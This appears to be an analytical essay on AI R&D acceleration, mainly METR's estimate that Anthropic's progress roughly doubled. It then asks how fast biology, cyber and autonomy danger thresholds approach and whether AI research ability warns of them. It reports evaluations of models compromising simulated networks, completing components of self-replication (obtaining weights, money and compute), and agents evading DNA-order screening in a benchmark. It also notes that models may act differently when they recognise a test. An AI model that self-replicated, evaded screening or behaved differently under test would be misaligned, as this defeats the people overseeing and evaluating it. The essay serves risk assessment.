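The Epoch Capabilities Index comes much closer than any of these figures to measuring how fast models improve. The best public score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, a plausible size given how the index responds to compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it gains about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. If better algorithms raise the index in the same way, ninefold growth in effective compute, as in Anthropic's example year, should add 6.5 × ln 9, or about 14 points. An index that rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute is a reasonable place to look for a change in the pace of progress.

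In the spring of 2026, the evidence for such a change came mainly from one model, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview, from April, scored roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, from February, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, too wide a range to settle much from a single model. In May, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the jump, and might not be repeatable. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

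The argument became public in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay describing AI progress as drastically faster. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei's essay also called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. The writer Ramez Naam replied in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the published measurements did not show an intelligence explosion. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He had also rescaled Mythos Preview's score to match public scores and found a smaller jump, although at least one of his other rescaled scores does not match the public figure for that model.

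Naam had a fair case on the public evidence, because Epoch's index showed no clear further acceleration in 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the estimate in the later card for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7 times. Neither card supported the claim that progress had stayed on its old trend.

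### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, used much better data. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, between August 12 and October 29 METR interviewed Anthropic staff and had access to information on training and computing capacity and to scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

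The unreleased models largely explain why METR saw an acceleration that Naam had not. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to the Indian Express. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models kept to the faster pace, which makes that argument hard to sustain. METR was also confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so Todd's alternative explanation does not account for the continued rise. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty. People still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

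So Amodei was right that Anthropic had sped up "drastically", if a factor of about two counts as drastic. Some specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi.

METR's result has serious limits. The benchmarks in the index favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train for, so the index may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Readers cannot check whether AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic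 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

METR's factor of two compares today's pace with last year's, not with the baseline rate, so it isn't the multiplier. If AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have sped up to 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and the multiplier is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's range. The last column gives the software speed-up each pace implies if training compute grows as before and normally supplies half of all progress.

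| Pace now (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's contribution | Multiplier | Wait for a threshold one baseline year away | Implied software speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 9.8 months | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 7.2 months | 3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5.6 months | 5 |

The multipliers are probably a little low, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. On the central estimate, software progress has tripled in speed. Davidson also set his threshold at a tripling, but he measured from the slower years of 2020 to 2023 and required AI to account for the whole speed-up.

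Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is harder to say. METR's central estimate just meets the pace test if the old pace is both the baseline rate and the fastest rate seen without AI's help. But if AI caused only 80% of the increase, the expected rate without AI is higher than the old pace. Progress would then have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to double that expected rate, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

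METR staff lean towards thinking that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues', wrote that the threshold looked "already crossed", as quoted by thezvi. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

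### Why activity has outrun the pace

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code and its staff feel 12 times as productive, yet its models improve only about twice as fast. If researchers' work again counts for a third of research effort, a 12-fold productivity gain multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress is then about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 derived from METR's figures. The agreement may be partly luck, since staff probably overestimate their productivity gain, but it shows that a very large gain for researchers is compatible with a much smaller one for AI progress.

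Chips account for most of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Agents now compete with those experiments for chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computation going to Astra-class training work fell by 59%, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed computation, which suggests that chips were scarce and researchers had other experiments waiting.

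Some algorithms also pay off only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise ability only until *A* equals *T*. Beyond that point, automated researchers could keep finding improvements with no effect until the company bought more chips. Real algorithms are probably less dependent on scale than this, and researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale only because computation was growing quickly.

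The steps that AI does not speed up take a growing share of the time. At Anthropic, the new constraint is human code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Better coding agents do not directly speed up these decisions.

AI may also use up the easy gains first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones for people. Such an agent finds many improvements in its first months, then progress slows unless the next agent can find harder ones. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, further work can at most double its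 speed.

These limits have not stopped the acceleration at Anthropic so far. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and thinks the pace could increase further by default. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR found that chips hardly matter or only that Anthropic expects to have enough of them.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

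A doubled pace could be a one-off gain or the start of compounding growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that growth is not yet compounding, because engineers' reports imply that research effort rises by at most 9% per index point, and compounding would require 15%.

The 9% figure is based on counting researchers' productivity as all of research effort. If their work makes up only a third of that effort, a fourfold uplift spread over 16 index points comes to about 3% per point. But both figures are averages since February 2025, and the effect per point has probably risen over that time.

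Cunningham and colleagues also offer a second way to estimate the same quantity, which does not depend on what engineers believe. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers by a measure of how far a more capable model can stand in for more copies of a weaker one. Older data put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. To get a product of 0.15, AI researchers would have to account for half of all research spending if the measure is 0.3, and all of it if the measure is 0.15. No company publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for people and experiments, but the 100-fold rise at OpenAI suggests that it is growing quickly.

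The 15% figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the requirement from 15% per point to about 7%, which is below the 9% from the engineers' reports but still above the 3%. If research effort has instead grown fivefold a year because companies now run so many agents, the requirement rises to about 23%. In a July note, METR (2026) reported that two of the paper's authors considered the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

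*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 the effect dies away. A company can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, because compounding starts small. It can also progress very fast while below 1 if its money, chips and staff keep growing. Anthropic's doubled pace alone therefore doesn't show whether the company is above or below 1.

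To find out which, researchers would need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving inside the companies, how they split research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish all three.

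## Do all the danger thresholds come closer at the same rate?

The thresholds probably do not all come closer at the same rate. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier rests mainly on an index of general ability, and no company defines a danger threshold on that index. Applying the estimate to biology, cyber and autonomy assumes that each dangerous ability improves along with general ability. The evidence supports this assumption well for cyber. For biology, the result depends on whether researchers test the model or the person using it. For autonomy, researchers have mostly tested parts of the ability in simplified settings.

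### One ability behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this extends to dangerous knowledge. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by it and compared the ranking with results on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers. The correlation was 87.5% in biology, 86.0% in cyber and 81.1% in chemistry. (The published figures have minus signs, because Ren and colleagues scored dangerous knowledge as a lack of safety.)

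Ruan and colleagues reported a related result the same year, in work on observational scaling laws. They treated principal components as coordinates in a "capability space" and could predict models' performance from them, including their performance as agents (recounted in Zhu 2026, *One Capability or Many?*).

Newer models show at least as strong a pattern. Zhu analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, although its data come from the same company's testing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and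 only five benchmarks.

These results make it unlikely that a model could improve greatly in general without also improving in biology and cyber. They are much weaker evidence about how fast the two improve relative to each other. Ren's and Zhu's correlations compare rankings, so they would be perfect even if each new model gained ten points in cyber for every point in biology.

Time also inflates these correlations. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so any two abilities that improve over the years will correlate, even if neither depends on the other. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. In a three-factor analysis, removing the release-date trend reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to about 60%. Some of that trend is real progress, so removing it may understate how much the abilities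 have in common.

A single score also misses some differences between models' abilities. Using the best-fitting statistical methods, Zhu predicted a held-back benchmark slightly more accurately from three factors than from one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model one ability score much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, mentions a second component that identifies models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths, a common profile among Claude models. If automated research improves coding more than other abilities, models' scores on this second component could change more than their scores on the first.

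The speed-up argument can hold even when domains improve at very different rates. Suppose that ability in each domain depends only on general ability, each in its own way, so that a model crosses each threshold at a fixed level of general ability. A speed-up multiplier of 2 then halves the wait for every threshold, even if cyber scores double within months while biology scores gain a few points a year. The argument is weaker when a threshold also depends on something else, such as laboratory time, special training data or the skill of the person using the model, or when some abilities speed up more than others.

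### Cyber has kept pace with software

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in all three domains. For cyber, it uses an 80% time horizon like METR's. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

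Cyber progress did not necessarily speed up by 70% in three months. The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a doubling time of eight months, but as an upper bound based on results going back to early 2023.

AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024. Cyber and software ability have therefore improved at nearly the same pace, as one would expect if general progress or progress in coding drives both.

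AISI's tasks soon became too easy to measure the newest models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Tests on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, more closely resemble a real attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps to take over a small, undefended corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it from start to finish, as Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

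AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

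Real networks could be harder to break into than the simulated one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

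These problems matter less for comparing one model with another, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position. In that comparison, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation. The ability to complete a particular attack can appear suddenly even while the length of tasks that models can complete grows smoothly.

### Biology depends on who does the work

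When researchers test models alone, biology looks further along than cyber. In AISI's tests, models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024, but no model completed an expert-level cyber task until 2025. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments.

People get less out of these models than the models' own scores suggest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Novices with AI help scored only 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, although they may have used weaker models. AI helps novices more with other kinds of desk work. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure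 for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks.

The largest trial in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

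So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or more than doubled the success rate, but it probably did not triple it. People in the AI group also tended to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

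The speed-up argument depends partly on why the models helped so little. If novices failed because they lacked practice with their hands, better models might change little, but if they failed because of bad advice, faster AI progress would bring biological thresholds closer much as it does cyber ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chats and found a lot of bad advice. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the hands-on step with pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

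If the other 31 had received good advice and then done equally well in the laboratory, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, mistakes on a step that needs no laboratory could have prevented up to half of the AI group's possible successes on that task.

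Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but apparently nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial using those models. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in the one task where they checked.

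*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither its own model nor Kimi K3 gave the novices material help, though the sample was small and one outlier affected the results. Reflection's laboratory trials are still early. The best biological evidence therefore concerns models about a year older than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

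### Self-replication in parts

For autonomy, AISI's RepliBench tests cover the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining its own weights, getting money and computing power, installing itself on new computers and continuing to run there. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

AISI thought those models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The RepliBench tests simplify each action and use simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay running. AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule out self-replication, because a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them.

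Suppose replication takes four stages, and a model succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability *p*⁴, which is about 1 in 160,000 when *p* is 5%, 13% when *p* is 60%, and 66% when *p* is 90%. Raising *p* from 5% to 60% therefore adds only 13 percentage points to the chance of replicating, while raising it from 60% to 90% adds 53. Real stages are neither independent nor equally hard, but an ability that requires many steps can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, even if underlying progress is steady.

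This is one reason not to rank the three domains by speed. From early 2023 to summer 2025, the best RepliBench score rose about twelvefold. If cyber task lengths doubled every eight months over the same period, they grew about thirteenfold. The similarity is not evidence that the two domains are advancing at the same rate, because the growth in RepliBench scores depends on how hard the tasks are. Had AISI chosen easier replication tasks, the first model might have scored 30%, and no later model could have scored much more than three times that, because scores stop at 100% while task lengths have no upper limit. Hong's ratio of 1.4 compares two groups of people at one time, so it is not a rate of progress.

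### Why progress is uneven

Models can test their own work much faster in cyber than in biology. A program that fails usually fails within seconds, and a computer can score huge numbers of practice attempts without a person watching. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, all within hours. In Hong's trial, people who had assembled a piece of DNA could wait up to 24 hours to learn whether it was correct. A developer training a model on real laboratory results would face similar delays for each one.

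Cyber work also draws on many of the same skills as AI research, such as writing code, running long experiments and working out why they failed. A company that trains a model for one will therefore probably make it better at the other. Copying a model onto rented computers uses these skills too.

Improvements in coding should carry over to biology more directly as robots take over more laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory tests, a robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

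Hands-on skill remains an obstacle for people without such robots, but its importance is disputed. Researchers call know-how that is learned through practice and hard to write down "tacit knowledge". Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, and whole procedures in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills.

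If they are right, faster AI progress could affect biology more than Hong's result suggests. The skills that take longest to learn are mostly judgement, which a better model could plausibly supply. Models can help less with manual skills, and participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But by Jia's estimates, a determined person could learn these skills in weeks.

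Developers can also weaken the link between a model's general ability and its dangerous abilities. AISI has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, although it is unclear how precise or effective the method is. It should be more practical in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, than in cyber, where finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

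How the thresholds are defined also affects how fast they come closer. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber concerns what a model can do without human intervention, and Zero Energy measures something close to that. Its High level for biology concerns how much a model helps novices, which depends partly on whether the novices ask good questions and notice wrong answers, so a model could improve a great deal before they did much better with it.

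Anthropic's autonomy threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access they give it. A company that hands more of its research to AI therefore moves closer to this threshold even if its models stay the same. Automated research could bring the threshold closer by more than the multiplier alone implies.

### Fixed time and AI-limited time

A simple model shows how much these differences could matter. Divide the wait for a threshold into *F*, the months of work that take the same time however fast AI improves, and *A*, the months that depend on AI progress. If one has to follow the other and the multiplier is *m*, the total wait is

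*t* = *F* + *A*/*m*.

With a multiplier of 2, a 12-month wait that depends entirely on AI progress falls to 6 months. If 6 of the 12 months are fixed laboratory work, the wait falls only to 9 months (6 + 6/2). The table gives the new wait, in months, for other cases. The 1.7 multiplier is derived above from METR's October estimate for Anthropic.

| Fixed part of a 12-month wait | Multiplier of 1.7 | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 |
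|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 9.5 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 9 months | 10.8 | 10.5 | 9.6 |

Faster progress can also change the order in which thresholds arrive. Suppose that at the baseline rate, a biological threshold is 10 months away and a cyber threshold is 12 months away. Faster research can shorten only 4 of the 10 months for biology, but all 12 for cyber. With a multiplier of 2, the cyber threshold arrives after 6 months and the biological one after 8. A company that had planned around the original order would be working on the wrong safeguards first.

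The months that a terrorist spends practising in a laboratory delay an attack, but they do not necessarily delay the biological threshold, which is meant to mark when a model becomes able to help. Counting those months as fixed time can therefore make the threshold seem further away than it is. Laboratory work delays the threshold only if the model's own improvement has to wait for it, for instance because developers need experimental data for training. It can also delay the discovery that a model can help. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended. With a multiplier of 2, models would have made a year's worth of baseline progress in that time.

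Fixed work can sometimes go on alongside AI progress. For example, a group could learn basic techniques while it waited for a better model. The wait for a usable weapon would then be the longer of *F* and *A*/*m*. If *F* is 6 months and *A* is 12 months, laboratory work adds no delay until the multiplier *m* passes 2.

Better models may shorten the laboratory work too. Cells grow at their own pace, but good advice can reduce the number of failed attempts. In Hong's trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts than the other group. If each attempt at a procedure takes two weeks and better advice cuts the attempts from ten to four, the work takes 8 weeks instead of 20.

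The formula also assumes that every domain gets the full multiplier. If automated research mainly improves coding, biology might get only part of it. If *p* now stands for the share of the extra progress that reaches a domain, the multiplier there is 1 + *p*(*m* − 1). For example, if *m* is 2 and half of the extra progress reaches biology, the multiplier for biology is 1.5. The 12-month wait with 6 fixed months then falls to 10 months instead of 9.

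None of the studies above measures this share. Correlations between past benchmark scores can't be used to estimate it, because they mostly reflect years when developers were adding compute and data, which improved many abilities together. Automated research may improve a narrower set of abilities. Someone could check this by running the same biological, cyber and autonomy tests on Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025, when the company's acceleration began.

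## Does AI research ability give early warning of other dangers?

So far, AI research ability has not given early warning of biological or cyber dangers. OpenAI treated models as High in biology and cyber, and rated one at its highest level for cyber, before it released a model that reached High for AI research. AI research ability could still give some warning of danger levels that models have not yet reached, most plausibly for novel biological weapons, but the tests for it share several weaknesses with the tests for the dangers themselves.

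### What a useful warning requires

Economists treat building permits as a leading indicator of construction. Builders need a permit before they start work, so permits usually rise some months before construction does. For AI research ability to give early warning in the same way, it would have to rise before ability in biology, cyber or autonomy does, and reliably enough that companies could act on it without too many false alarms. The measurement would also have to be hard to manipulate, because a company has a financial reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold, and a model may perform differently when it recognises a test.

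The warning must also leave time to act. Suppose that at the baseline rate, AI research ability reaches some level *L* months before a danger threshold arrives. A multiplier of *m* shortens that lead to *L*/*m*. If testing and reporting take *d* months, the time left is

*L*/*m* − *d*.

If a company has a 12-month lead at the baseline rate of AI progress and a two-month delay, it has 10 months left at that rate, four months if progress is twice as fast, and about 12 days if it is five times as fast. Companies most need the lead when AI progress speeds up, but that is also when it shrinks.

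People who expect AI research ability to give early warning of other dangers may be making either of two claims. One, about the level of ability, is that a model that is very good at AI research will soon be dangerous in other ways. The other, about pace, is that danger thresholds will arrive sooner than planned if AI progress is speeding up. Evidence for one claim doesn't settle the other, because a company could have excellent research agents but too few chips to go any faster, or it could double its pace by buying chips while its agents contributed little.

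### The order so far

Developers' decisions offer a rough test of the claim about level. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's current threshold for known (non-novel) chemical and biological weapons covers much the same ability. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

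OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1. The table also gives the latest decisions on AI research and on novel weapons.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Treated as reached (ASL-3), as a precaution |
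| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not reached |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Not reached |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI research | High |

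Google has apparently not declared either of its AI research levels reached.

OpenAI's High rating for AI research came 16 months after it treated a model as High in biology, nine months after it treated one as High in cyber, and 11 weeks after it rated one Critical in cyber. The AI research threshold therefore gave no early warning of those three levels. OpenAI got more notice from testing the dangers directly. It published its preparations for High in biology in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, and its August announcement about Astra came 25 days before the Critical rating. A leading indicator is useful only if it can give more notice than those few weeks.

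The order partly reflects where companies set their thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can help novices, but in AI research it must match a good mid-career engineer. If OpenAI had set a lower bar for AI research, such as finding and fixing bugs in training code, a model might have cleared it before ChatGPT agent appeared. The table therefore shows that the current AI research thresholds come late, but not that research ability itself always lags.

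Companies have also been more cautious about biology. Both 2025 decisions were precautions taken under uncertainty, whereas OpenAI seems to have waited for strong evidence on AI research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The poll question closely follows the definition of High. The sample is small, but since almost everyone preferred the model, it has probably been past that threshold for some time.

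OpenAI's date is also uncertain because an internal model could have reached High before GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model at that level that the company has released. In that case, OpenAI would have had more warning than anyone else.

Whether Anthropic's AI research threshold comes before its novel-weapons threshold depends on a disputed judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the novel-weapons threshold but disputes its finding that the model also falls short of the AI research threshold. Anthropic published that finding only days after METR estimated that progress at the company had nearly doubled. METR's estimate concerns a newer internal model. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the previous model, and METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. thezvi considers Mythos 5.2 and the newer model close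 enough that Anthropic could not confidently rule out the AI research threshold. If he is right, that threshold has come first and could serve as a warning of the novel-weapons threshold.

### The levels still ahead

OpenAI has begun preparing for its Critical threshold in biology. According to thezvi, it is developing four representative scenarios to identify the potential threats and the safeguards they would require. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its threshold for novel weapons, and its tests of Mythos 5.2 give some idea of what is still missing.

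Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributed this to poor judgement by the model, which cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were.

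Infobae reports a similar complaint about AI research from some OpenAI researchers, who find the agents lacking in "research taste" and say that the agents' output needs close checking before anyone scales it up. If the same weakness limits models in both fields, it may disappear from AI research first, because experiments there give quick feedback. Better judgement in AI research would then be an early sign that models were approaching the novel-weapons level, even though good engineering was not an early sign of the novice level.

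Whether people or AI systems come up with the research ideas may therefore be more informative than how many engineering tasks agents complete. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with identifying key insights, and another said that his own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. These are only a few anecdotes, and the researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Judgement learned from thousands of quick training experiments also may not carry over to biology, where experiments are slow and much of the relevant experience is never published.

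There is less reason to expect AI research ability to give any early warning of autonomy dangers. The act of handing research to AI moves a company closer to Anthropic's autonomy threshold, so the company could easily reach that threshold first.

### Watching the pace instead

Faster progress brings thresholds forward almost by definition, at least in the domains it reaches, but the speed-up is hard to notice in time. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress began to rise around October 2025, 11 months before Astra reached Critical in cyber. METR published that estimate two months after the Critical rating, and the public evidence in between was too weak to settle whether progress had sped up.

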